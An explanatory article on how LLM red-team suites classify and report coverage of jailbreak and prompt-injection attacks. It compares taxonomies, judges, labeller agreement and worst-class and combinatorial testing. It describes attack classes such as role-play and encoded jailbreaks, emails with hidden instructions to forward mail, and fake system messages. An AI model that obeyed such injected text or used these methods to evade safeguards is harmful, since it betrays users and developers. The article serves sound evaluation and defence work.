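# Jailbreak and prompt-injection classes as a way to state what an LLM red-team suite covers

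## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what a suite's coverage means

A red-team suite is a collection of attacks run against a large language model (LLM), or an application built on one, to find out which attacks work. Developers run suites before a release, and researchers publish them as benchmarks. Most of the attacks are text. Some are jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions that an application or its user gave the model.

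No suite can hold every such text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) over a vocabulary of 100,000. A few thousand attacks are a tiny fraction of that, so a reader learns little from a suite's size and needs to know which kinds of attack it contains. Suite builders therefore sort attacks into threat classes, the kinds defined by a classification scheme, and state which classes they test and sometimes which they leave out. That statement is the suite's declared coverage. Readers can compare it with a wider scheme to find untested classes before any attacks are run, provided that the suite and the scheme use the class names in the same way. Often they don't, even for "jailbreak" and "prompt injection".

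### Attacks, target and judge

Besides its attacks, a suite needs a target and a judge. The target may be a bare model or an application that gives the model a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), documents to read and tools to use. The judge determines from the target's response whether the attack reached its goal. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a second LLM or a person.

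A hypothetical suite has 100 tests for an email assistant that reads a user's mail, drafts replies and can forward messages. Sixty are role-play jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character who would answer a request the model normally refuses. Thirty are encoded jailbreaks, which put the forbidden request in a cipher or other encoding so that the safeguards fail to recognise it. The other ten hide injections in incoming emails to try to make the assistant forward mail to a stranger.

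The usual result of such a suite is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. If r, e and i are the success rates of the role-play, encoded and email attacks, the rate for the whole suite is 0.6r + 0.3e + 0.1i, so the mix of tests determines how much each weakness counts. An assistant that gives away its owner's mail in all ten email injections but resists all ninety jailbreaks has a rate of 10%. So does an assistant that gives in to ten of the sixty role-play attacks and resists everything else.

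The attack success rate is an average over the texts that somebody chose to put in the suite, whereas an attacker wants the text most likely to work out of all possible texts. An average of 2% could mean that two texts in a hundred work every time. Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as a search for the text x that maximises Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's response and O is the attacker's objective. They use a probability because the same text can work on one run and fail on the next.

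An attack's reported success rate also depends on how the judge scores responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares the scoring rules of several public benchmarks. HarmBench uses classifiers that return a yes or a no. StrongREJECT also grades how specific and convincing an answer is, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. WASP, a test for agents that browse the web, records separately whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. If an email assistant started forwarding a message to the attacker but never sent it, the attack would succeed on the first measure and fail on the second. Maple and colleagues conclude that these scoring choices, together with differences in prompts and targets, make success rates hard to compare across benchmarks.

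Maple and colleagues' own benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, adds a baseline measured without attacks. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unmodified and then with jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rate without an attack was therefore more than half the rate under attack, which an attack success rate alone would not show. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the "resilience gap".

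### Three basic definitions

Damianakis and Psounis describe a model's input as having three parts: the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, web pages, emails and tool output. The model is supposed to follow instructions in the first two and treat the third only as information.

A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to swear, and a user gets it to swear by having it play a foul-mouthed pirate. No application is involved, and there may be no system prompt.

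In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types text that overrides the application's instructions. In one of Damianakis and Psounis's examples, a user gets a translation tool to write code. The attack breaks only the rule limiting the tool to translation, since the code may be harmless and most chat models would write it on request.

An indirect prompt injection reaches the model inside content that someone else wrote. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security non-profit's list of top risks for LLM applications, gives a mild example. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant, unaware of the instruction, uses an LLM to improve a CV for the job, and the model's output triggers the detection. OWASP classes this as unintentional injection. Red-team suites test deliberate injection, and Damianakis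 and Psounis exclude the unintentional kind because they require an attacker.

Both sorts of injection make text from a lower level of authority override an instruction from a higher one. Damianakis and Psounis find roughly the same order of authority in several vendors' documents: the model trainer's hard rules and safety training, the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt, the user's message, and finally tool outputs and web pages, which have no authority. A jailbreak targets the top level. This order is a summary rather than a standard, and vendors disagree about some of the ranks, such as where the model's own earlier turns belong.

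### The disputed boundary

On this account, a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Blue41, a blog at KU Leuven, likewise calls jailbreaking an attacker's goal and injection a method. An attack can therefore meet both definitions, and its class can change with its target. The pirate prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection when a user sends it to a bare model. If the same user sends it to a shop's chatbot whose system prompt requires politeness, it also overrides that instruction, which makes it a direct injection as well.

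*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt injection" only for attacks that come through external data sources, and "jailbreaking" for bypassing safety alignment. The hijacked translation tool fits neither definition well, because the attacker typed the text himself and didn't have to bypass any safety training. It does fit the paper's second classification, a grid of targets and techniques, which has a column for attacks on the priority of instructions. A rule relevant to agents puts attacks that succeed through harmful output in a different row from attacks that need the model to act, for example by forwarding mail.

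Maple and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a form of prompt manipulation that evades safety policy. They list instruction override as a jailbreaking mechanism, alongside role-play and encoding, whereas Damianakis and Psounis treat the overriding of trusted instructions as what distinguishes a prompt injection.

OWASP has changed how its *LLM01* entry relates jailbreaking to prompt injection. An earlier edition gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The 2025 edition makes it one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on August 3, which places jailbreaking within direct injection, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software. So when a suite's documentation maps its tests to "LLM01", what that label implies about jailbreaking depends on the edition. The 2025 edition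 also gives a practical reason to distinguish the two. Application developers can build some protection against injection into system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continual updates to the model's training, which is usually another company's job.

MITRE, a US research organisation, gives jailbreaks and prompt injection separate entries in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but the entries overlap. *LLM Jailbreak* lists instruction override as a common strategy, and *LLM Prompt Injection* includes direct prompts meant to generate harmful content, which describes many jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak* also covers attackers who alter a model's weights, which involves no prompt and so cannot be prompt injection.

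Applied to three cases, the definitions come out as follows.

| Definitions from | Role-play makes a bare model break its safety training | Typed text makes a translation tool write code | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
| Iyer and colleagues | Jailbreak | Fits neither definition well | Prompt injection |
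| Maple and colleagues | Jailbreak | Not a jailbreak | Not a jailbreak |
| OWASP, 2025 | Jailbreak, and so a prompt injection | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
| MITRE | Jailbreak, and direct injection if the aim is harmful content | Direct injection | Indirect injection |

The choice of definition changes what a vendor can truthfully claim for the email suite. Under OWASP's 2025 wording, all 100 tests are prompt injections. Under the definition of Iyer and colleagues, ten are. Under that of Damianakis and Psounis, the number is ten plus however many of the ninety jailbreaks also override the assistant's system prompt, and counting those requires reading that prompt. A customer who is worried about hostile email and reads "100 prompt-injection tests" will be badly misled, even though the label is accurate under OWASP's wording. Damianakis and Psounis's definition is the most useful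 of these for stating coverage, because it separates the attacker's goal from the method of attack.

### Hazard and attack

Maple and colleagues draw a similar distinction for harmful content. A hazard is a category of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm or a violation of privacy, and an attack is the mechanism that causes the harm. They use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. Hazards and attacks vary independently, so a tester can use one attack for every hazard or many attacks for the same hazard. Their benchmark takes 24 requests from each of eleven hazards and transforms them with a set of jailbreak techniques.

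A suite's coverage can be shown as a grid with hazards down the side and attacks across the top. The sixty role-play tests in the email suite could ask for content from all eleven hazards and still fill only one column. "Covers weapons, hate, privacy and self-harm" would then be a true description of those tests, but a reader couldn't learn from it which attacks they use.

The means need dividing further. Damianakis and Psounis separate an attack's request from its delivery, which is how the text reaches the model, and from its construction, which is how the attacker built the text apart from what it asks for. They also set aside the search method, which is whether a person wrote the text or an algorithm found it. The description of the email suite mixes these categories. "Role-play" and "encoded" are constructions, "hidden in incoming emails" is a delivery, and "forward mail" is a goal.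 The description doesn't show how the ten injections were constructed. All ten might be the same blunt command in slightly different words, and there may be no test in which a role-play or an encoded instruction arrives by email. The first thing to know about any published scheme is which of these axes it uses.

### Listed, tested, withstood

Saying that a suite "covers" a class can mean any of three easily confused claims. The weakest is that the suite's documentation lists the class. The documentation may describe broader coverage than the tests provide. For example, if the email suite's description listed "prompt injection", the only tests behind that label would be ten attempts at one goal through one channel.

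A stronger claim is that the suite tests the class. This is true only if attacks of that class reached the target and the judge was able to score the results. If the test software strips hidden text from the ten emails before the assistant reads them, the log will show ten failed attacks even though none reached the assistant. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but left one, which worked by deceptive framing, out of their figures because of a limitation in their evaluator. Respan points out that a tester who can only converse with an application cannot check its supply chain or whether its data has been poisoned, and advises reporting categories that no test reached as untested, never as part of a pass.

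Most readers want to know that the target withstands the whole class, a claim that goes beyond any list of tests. Suppose that all ten email injections fail. Even if they were a random draw from the class, a true success rate of 26% would produce ten failures in a row about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With sixty failures out of sixty, the same would be true of a success rate of about 5%. Real attackers also do not draw at random. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt in response to the last failure, looking for the attacks in the class that still work.

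A low success rate can also have causes other than resistance. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The explanations they offer include real robustness, evaluator errors, refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak regardless of what it asks for, and failure to understand the transformed request. A model that cannot read a cipher will pass all thirty encoded tests, but a more capable model that replaces it in the same email assistant may be able to read the cipher.

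## Whether different people assign the same class

A coverage statement depends on someone's decisions about which class each attack belongs to. A reader can check it by classifying the attacks again, but this works only if two people using the same scheme sort the attacks in much the same way. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the classification scheme behind the MLCommons benchmark and require such agreement of any scheme used for benchmarking. Without it, a class's success rate can change between releases because someone sorted the prompts differently, even if the models haven't changed.

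### Attack names

People can't sort attacks into classes by name alone, because researchers don't use the names consistently. In the research papers that Iyer and colleagues collected, the most common attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another method for generating jailbreaks automatically, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. Someone comparing two suites by attack name could easily mistake one attack for two.

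The papers yielded 6,366 mentions of attacks, which Iyer and colleagues reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging spellings and aliases. They curated more than 50 groups of variants by hand and added rules to keep GCG from being merged into a general term such as "gradient-based". Fewer than 5% of the distinct attacks had names that matched a class in their scheme, even roughly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, sorted the rest from their names and descriptions and was instructed to match them by mechanism rather than by similar names.

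### Rules for assigning a class

Iyer and colleagues' scheme has 507 leaves (its narrowest classes), each in one cell of a grid of four targets and six techniques. The rule about harmful output and harmful action separates two of the targets. Getting a model to write malware is safety bypass, while getting it to run code, call a tool or write a file is system hijacking. Safety bypass needs content filtering as a defence, and system hijacking needs access controls and sandboxing.

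An attack's technique class depends on which defence would defeat it. An encoded request counts as obfuscation because a model that could decode every representation would recognise it. A plain command to ignore the system prompt counts as instructional because a model that strictly followed the order of authority would not obey it.

The MLCommons scheme is a tree with 17 leaves, and the labeller must assign each prompt to exactly one leaf according to its dominant mechanism, the main way it gets a harmful request past the safeguards. Each branching uses a single criterion, so a labeller never has to choose between, say, a class based on format and one based on intent. The stated aim is deterministic labelling, in which the same prompt always receives the same label (MLCommons, 2026).

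Before calling the tree finished, the developers required, among other things, that every attack they had collected fit exactly one leaf. That condition covers only how they classify their own examples, which is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Maple and colleagues use the same rule in the v1.0 benchmark, but the agreement between human raters they discuss there is about whether a model's response is unsafe, not which class the attack belongs to.

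Damianakis and Psounis label smaller units, called spans. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one part of the attack, such as its apparent source or the reason it gives for complying. Their scheme, PIAtlas, has six classes of construction, and an attack with several spans can have several classes. The labeller first decodes any hidden text, because the other tests depend on the decoded words, and then checks for four more classes in a fixed order. The last check is for "instruction manipulation", the class of commands and overrides. Nearly every injection receives this class, and an injection that fits no other class receives only this one.

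Short rules cover the cases labellers are likely to confuse. A claim of authority in prose is social engineering, but a fake system tag that makes the same claim is structural spoofing. Arguing the model out of refusing is social engineering, whereas forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Asking the model to translate the attacker's request is instruction manipulation, and writing the request in another language is obfuscation. A labeller can apply all of these rules by reading the text, without guessing at the attacker's intent. To choose a dominant mechanism, the labeller must also judge which part of the prompt contributes most to the attack.

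### One label or several

With one label per attack, the class counts add up to the size of the suite and every success belongs to one class. In the methodology paper, Maple and colleagues warn that putting a prompt in several categories inflates coverage figures and makes comparisons between releases unreliable. Ten nearly identical emails could "cover" three classes if each contained a fake tag, a claim of authority and a command. If the emails worked, the labels wouldn't show which of the three made the attack succeed.

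However, a single label does not record combinations of classes, which are common. In the attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from public benchmarks, the median template has two classes and three techniques (subdivisions of classes). A one-label rule would discard at least one class for the 61.7% of templates that have more than one.

MLCommons avoids the hardest choices by leaving out prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates, and reserves them for a later version of the scheme. The benchmark therefore does not measure how a model copes with those combinations, which attackers can still use. The grid of Iyer and colleagues has a related gap. It has no leaves in the cell for attacks that must get past both the separation of instructions from data and the safety training, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that makes a model produce harmful content. Iyer and colleagues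 attribute this to the compound nature of such attacks, although they note that researchers have demonstrated some.

Coverage statements are better based on several labels per test than on one, provided the suite publishes each test's labels. A reader can then see that three of the classes come from the same ten emails. If the builder recorded only one label per test, a reader would have to reread the attack texts to find the others.

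### Agreement on the grid

In one of three checks on their classifications, Iyer and colleagues had two domain experts review 200 of Gemini's labels, with extra items from the smaller categories. The reported accuracy is 92.0% (184 correct, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the wrong leaf in the right category. The experts only had to accept or reject Gemini's label, which is easier than choosing one from 507. The result also depends on how strict the reviewer is. When Iyer and colleagues compared two annotators, one accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other 72%.

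That comparison was the second check. Two experts labelled 115 items without seeing each other's answers. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the items and the same cell for 86.1%. Some matches happen by luck, so Iyer and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned classes at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people each label 90 of the email suite's 100 tests as jailbreaks and 10 as injections without reading them, they will agree on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and kappa will be about 0. With 507 leaves, chance agreement is rare, so the leaf-level kappa of 0.70 is almost the same as the raw agreement. Kappa for the 24 cells is 0.84.

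Most disagreements about leaves do little to weaken a coverage statement. In 29 of the 34, one annotator accepted Gemini's leaf and the other proposed a more specific one in the same branch. But the annotators put 16 items in different cells, and still disagreed on 12 of them after discussion. Disagreements about cells were most common in information disclosure (six of 15 items) and service disruption (four of 15). Those samples are small, but they suggest that a suite's claim to cover either category is harder to check than its claim to cover jailbreaks.

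For the third check, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabelled the 200 items with the same prompt. It chose the same target row as Gemini for 94.5% of items, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. Of the 39 items that the models put in different cells, 28 were in the same row but differed in technique, most often between persuasion and obfuscation or between instructional and obfuscation. The other 11 were in different rows, six of them split between harmful output and harmful action. Some of the agreement on rows is due to chance, since about three quarters of the scheme's leaves are in one row. Even so, the two models agreed much better on what an attack targets than on how it works. Iyer and colleagues mapped published benchmarks to the grid by hand, so these disagreements do not directly affect their audit.

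The models classified names and short descriptions taken from research papers. A person labelling a suite has the attack texts, often without an explanation of how each attack was meant to work. These figures don't show how well two people would agree when classifying those texts.

### Agreement on PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis tested labels on attack texts. A language model assigned the classes and techniques and quoted the words that supported each label. The first author then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels or the texts' sources.

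Because a record can have several labels, they measure agreement by micro-F1, which pools the labels from all records. It equals 2m / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of labels each labeller gave and m is the number that both gave to the same record. If one labeller gives an email three classes and the other gives it two of those three, the score for that email is 4/5, or 0.8. Agreement between the model and the first author was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Agreement between two runs of the model on 64 records was 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques.

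Micro-F1 does not correct for chance, and a class assigned to nearly every record raises it. If records had two classes on average, and both labellers always agreed on instruction manipulation, an overall score of 0.97 would mean 0.94 on the remaining classes, which is still high. A more serious limitation is that the only human reference is the first author, who helped devise the scheme. The scores show that a language model can reproduce that author's reading of the rules, but a red-teamer with only the published rules might read them differently. The two runs don't resolve this, since a model can make the same mistake twice. The 0.97 is therefore no evidence that PIAtlas is easier to apply than the grid, where the 86.1% comes from two people.

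Under both schemes, people agree less on the class as the classes get narrower. So others can check a suite's coverage more reliably when it is stated in six classes or 24 cells than when it is stated as a list of dozens of techniques.

### A second labeller for the email suite

Suppose the builder of the email suite uses the grid. The builder puts the 60 role-play tests under safety bypass by persuasion and the 30 encoded tests under safety bypass by obfuscation. The ten injected emails go under system hijacking by indirect injection, because they succeed only if the assistant forwards mail. The builder therefore declares that the suite covers three cells.

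A second labeller agrees about the ninety jailbreaks but puts the ten emails under information exfiltration, because the attacker is after the owner's mail. The rule about output and action doesn't settle this, because it separates system hijacking from safety bypass but not from information exfiltration. Iyer and colleagues' annotators disagreed in the same way about an attack that extracts documents from a retrieval system. The suite still covers three cells, but its coverage statement now lists information exfiltration instead of system hijacking. A customer worried that an assistant might delete files or send payments would be somewhat reassured by the first labeller's statement but not by the second's, although the tests are identical.

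The two labellers agree on 90 of the 100 tests. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 0.82, close to the 0.84 the experts reached. Kappa for the whole suite can therefore be good even when the labellers disagree on every test in one class. Small classes are the most vulnerable to this, because a few changed labels can empty them.

PIAtlas would avoid this dispute because it classifies an attack's construction and not the attacker's goal, but its class lists are just as sensitive to a few labels. Suppose all ten emails contain a command, and two also claim in prose to come from the owner's manager. The first labeller adds social engineering to those two, and the second overlooks the claim. Micro-F1 over the ten emails is 20/22, or 0.91, but social engineering is missing from the second labeller's class list.

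A suite's builder can guard against both problems by reporting agreement for each class, along with the number of tests both labellers put in it, and by publishing each test's label with the words or rule it was based on. Damianakis and Psounis release their labels with the supporting quotations. The customer could then see that all ten emails try to get mail forwarded and that the labellers disagree only about what to call it.

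## The argument that untested classes hide weaknesses

Once a suite's tests have reliable labels, a reader can list the classes it leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that omitting a class can make a target look more robust than it is, however hard the tester works on the others. AutoPI is a program that writes injections for every technique in PIAtlas, but the argument applies to any suite. It starts from the idea that robustness is a worst-case property, meaning that a target is robust only if it resists every technique.

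### The worst class

Let f be the target, C the set of all attack classes, and S the classes that a suite tests. A scenario is one task for the target paired with one goal for the attacker. R_c(f) is the target's survival against class c, meaning the share of scenarios in which it holds out against an attacker who makes a best effort but may use only that class. Then

min_{c∈S} R_c(f) ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c(f)

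Testing more classes might reveal a lower survival rate but can't raise the minimum, so the lowest rate among the tested classes is at least as high as the lowest among all classes. The two are equal only if the suite tests a class that has, or ties for, the lowest rate overall.

Suppose all ten emails in the email suite contain plain commands, and none contains a fake system message, which is text formatted to look as if it came from the application. The survival rates below are invented.

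| Class | Tests in the suite | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 60 | 0.95 |
| Encoded jailbreaks | 30 | 0.90 |
| Plain commands in email | 10 | 0.80 |
| Fake system messages in email | 0 | 0.50 |

The suite's worst-class survival is 0.80, but the true figure is 0.50. If survival against fake messages were 0.85, omitting that class would do no harm, and the suite's results would be the same. So the inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. It also doesn't show that any particular untested class is weak, and finding that out requires running the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis call worst-class survival an illustration, and their practical measure is technique coverage, the share of a scheme's classes or techniques with at least one successful attack.

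### What an average leaves out

Suppose the suite's tests succeed at the rates the table implies: 3 of the 60 role-plays, 3 of the 30 encoded requests and 2 of the 10 emails. The attack success rate is then 8%. For the same assistant, it would be 15.5% with 10 role-plays, 30 encoded requests and 60 emails. Adding ten tests with fake system messages to the original suite would raise the rate from 8% to 11.8%, and adding a hundred would raise it to 29%. The original suite's rate would stay at 8% even if the developer made the assistant immune to fake system messages, because an average doesn't reflect improvements in an omitted class.

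*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack success rate to a survival rate in a drug trial. The trial's rate is an estimate for some population of patients, and two trials are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. For a red-team suite, the population comes from a threat model, which specifies a distribution over attacks and what counts as success. The email suite's builder in effect chose such a distribution by writing 60 role-plays and 10 emails, perhaps only because role-plays were easier to write.

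The lowest class rate is noisy when classes have few tests. Suppose a target survives 90% of attacks in each of 20 classes, and a tester runs ten independent attacks per class. There is about a 77% chance that at least one class will show a survival rate of 70% or less, even though no class is weaker than the others. An average over all 200 tests would be much steadier. Errors by the judge can also make the wrong class look weakest. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system. They note that its errors can also differ between attack methods. A suite should therefore report the rate and number of tests for each class, not only the lowest rate.

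### An attacker who chooses for each scenario

Worst-class survival can be too optimistic, because an attacker doesn't have to use the same class everywhere. Suppose an attacker wants the email assistant to forward mail in ten scenarios. Plain commands work in scenarios 1 and 2, and fake system messages work in scenarios 3 to 7. Survival is 0.8 against plain commands and 0.5 against fake system messages, as in the table. But an attacker who picks the better class for each scenario succeeds in seven of the ten, which lowers survival to 0.3.

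A suite with only fake messages would therefore contain the weakest class and still overstate the assistant's robustness. This result depends on which scenarios each class succeeds in. If plain commands had worked in scenarios 3 and 4 instead, survival would have stayed at 0.5. Readers need the results for each scenario, not just the class rates, to distinguish these cases.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this point about image classifiers with an extreme case. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different image. Every attack has a success rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, yet an attacker who chooses the right attack for each image always succeeds. Goodfellow recommends "attack bundling", in which the tester takes the best attack for each example before averaging. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019)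 gives the same advice. Without bundling, defence A can be stronger against one attack and defence B against another, which doesn't settle which to use.

The worst-class figure also depends on how finely a scheme divides attacks. If the two kinds of email attack were one class, a best-effort attacker could use either, and that class's survival would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. Two suites can therefore report different worst-class figures for the same assistant because their schemes divide attacks differently. Bundled results don't depend on the scheme, provided that the suites run the same attacks.

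Bundling assumes the attacker can try several attacks and see which one works. Goodfellow lists cases where this fails, such as a service that bans accounts for suspicious attempts, or an attacker with little time. Someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant may never learn whether the message had any effect. AutoPI's attacker, by contrast, knows the user's task, reads a transcript of each attempt and gets up to several hundred attempts per scenario. Damianakis and Psounis say the results therefore don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

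### What the argument assumes

The inequality holds even if classes overlap, but overlap makes a list of untested classes unreliable. A suite's "social engineering" tests may already contain the fake system messages that a reader thinks are missing. Damianakis and Psounis require non-overlapping classes so they can credit each success to one class, but one attack can belong to several PIAtlas classes. An attacker "restricted to" fake system messages will normally put a command inside them, which also counts as instruction manipulation. AutoPI's generator, a language model asked to write an injection with one sub-technique, could also use a different one or combine several. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had another model label the successful injections from the text alone.

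C must also include every class that attackers use. If it omits the class where the model is weakest, the minimum over C is too high, and even a suite that tests all of C will miss the weakness. In the PIAtlas paper, Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and their coverage a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. They report that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class, which is good evidence about known attacks but can't rule out an attack that nobody has described yet. The six classes also describe only how an attack is constructed. An email assistant could pass tests of all six and still be vulnerable to an attack in a calendar invitation, because the suite tried only one form of delivery.

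The best-effort assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice. R_c(f) is defined by an attacker who tries hard, so a few weak tests will make survival look higher than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a model judged robust against a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a better one. Adding one weak test for fake system messages would remove that class from the list of omissions without revealing the weakness.

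Success rates are also comparable across classes only if the effort is similar. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison between GCG and a method that samples many responses under different settings. The sampling method had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, but it had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392). In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, sampling 50 responses to each unmodified harmful request gave a success rate of 83%. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Much of a class's apparent strength can therefore come from the number of attempts.

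An attacker free to use any class can also miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to a form of structural spoofing in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough. On a fixed budget, though, adding a class to a suite leaves fewer attempts for the others, which can make each class's result less reliable.

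### Combinations of classes

Testing each class alone misses attacks that work only when classes are combined. Six classes give 15 pairs and 63 non-empty sets (2^6 − 1). Most templates in public benchmarks combine at least two classes. AutoPI's experiments specified one sub-technique per injection, and Damianakis and Psounis leave deliberate combinations to future work.

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs whose settings interact. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, that progressively fewer failures need three or more, and that it has seen none that needed more than six. Testers can therefore cover all combinations of a few factors at a time instead of all combinations of every factor. They use a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. *TestifAI*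 (2026) applies the idea to deep-learning systems and describes a 2-way array over three kinds of image distortion. The array includes every combination of severity levels for any two of the distortions, while the third can be at any level.

Nearly every injection contains instruction manipulation, so a tester can treat that PIAtlas class as always present and vary only whether each of the other five is present or absent. Those five classes form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 possible settings, which makes 40 in total. The following six tests cover all 40, whereas testing every combination of the five classes would take 32 tests.

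| Test | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing (such as role-play) | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten pairs, such as structural spoofing with social engineering, appear only in the first test. If that attack fails, the pair may still work without the other three classes, because obfuscation might have made the text unreadable to the model or the mixture might have looked suspicious. Testing the plain command, each of the five classes alone and each pair alone avoids this problem and takes 16 tests.

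The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. A test that marks obfuscation as "present" could use a simple cipher or a translation into French. If the values for each class are instead its individual techniques plus "absent", there are 60,480 combinations. A 2-way array then needs at least 72 tests, because obfuscation has nine values and social engineering has eight. Even then, each combination gets only one wording and one run.

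NIST says that testing all pairs is not enough, because many software failures occur only when more than two factors combine. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) explain that if every fault in a program needed at most n factors, testing all n-way combinations would be practically exhaustive, but nobody can know n in advance. NIST's limit of six factors comes from failures in conventional software and may not apply to language models.

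Combinatorial coverage is still useful for an audit because a reader can count combinations from a suite's labels without running any attacks. *RACC* (2026) counts combinations of concepts in LLM safety tests. On one benchmark, jailbreak attacks increased this coverage by an average of 26.78%, about twice the 13.22% from an ordinary expansion of the suite. However, a suite with higher coverage does not necessarily find more failures. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests can cover more of a network's neurons without detecting defects any better, so it judges suites by the failures they expose.

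### Equal treatment or risk

The worst-class argument gives a class the same importance whether attackers use it every day or almost never. Many security teams consider this a poor use of limited time. MITRE's *Published Projects* describes a ranking of techniques from ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, on the grounds that defending against all of them is impractical. The ranking is based on how common a technique is, whether it is a choke point for many attacks, and whether defenders can act on it. According to Microsoft, the data on how common techniques were came from 1.1 million recorded encounters across 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021.

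On this view, a suite should weight each class by its likelihood and by the damage a successful attack would do. An email injection that sends a contract to a competitor, for example, might do far more damage than a role-play that produces a rude poem. Counting classes equally isn't neutral either, because splitting one class in two doubles its weight.

The main difficulty is that the likelihood of each class changes as attackers switch to what works. Suppose 90% of injected emails contain plain commands and 10% contain fake system messages. With the survival rates in the table, 23% of attempts succeed (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%). If attackers all switch to fake system messages because they work better, the rate rises to 50%. A suite weighted by the earlier attacks would have put little effort into testing fake system messages.

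Frequency records are also incomplete. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of the techniques appeared in none of them during the study period. Attackers may not have used those techniques, or nobody may have noticed or reported their use. These replies apply to likelihood much more than to damage, since leaking a contract does the same harm however rare the attack was.

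Risk-based testing doesn't have to ignore classes. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, uses six overlapping risk categories, including privacy leaks and adversarial misuse, and makes each one a separate test objective. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine the two principles mathematically. Their search chooses a set of prompts A to maximise

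Σ_i Σ_j w_j · V_j(p_i, M(p_i))

where M(p_i) is the model's response to prompt p_i, V_j scores the vulnerability it shows in threat category j from 0 to 1, and w_j is the importance of that category. The search must also meet a minimum for coverage, the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. Importance therefore affects the total score, but each category counts equally towards coverage.

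That constraint requires successful attacks, not just attempts. If a model resists every attack in one of the six categories, no set of prompts can reach full coverage, even if the tester tried that category hundreds of times. A minimum number of serious attempts per class is a better rule for stating what a suite tests. The builder can then assign the remaining tests by likelihood and damage, and publish the rates by class so that customers can apply their own weights.

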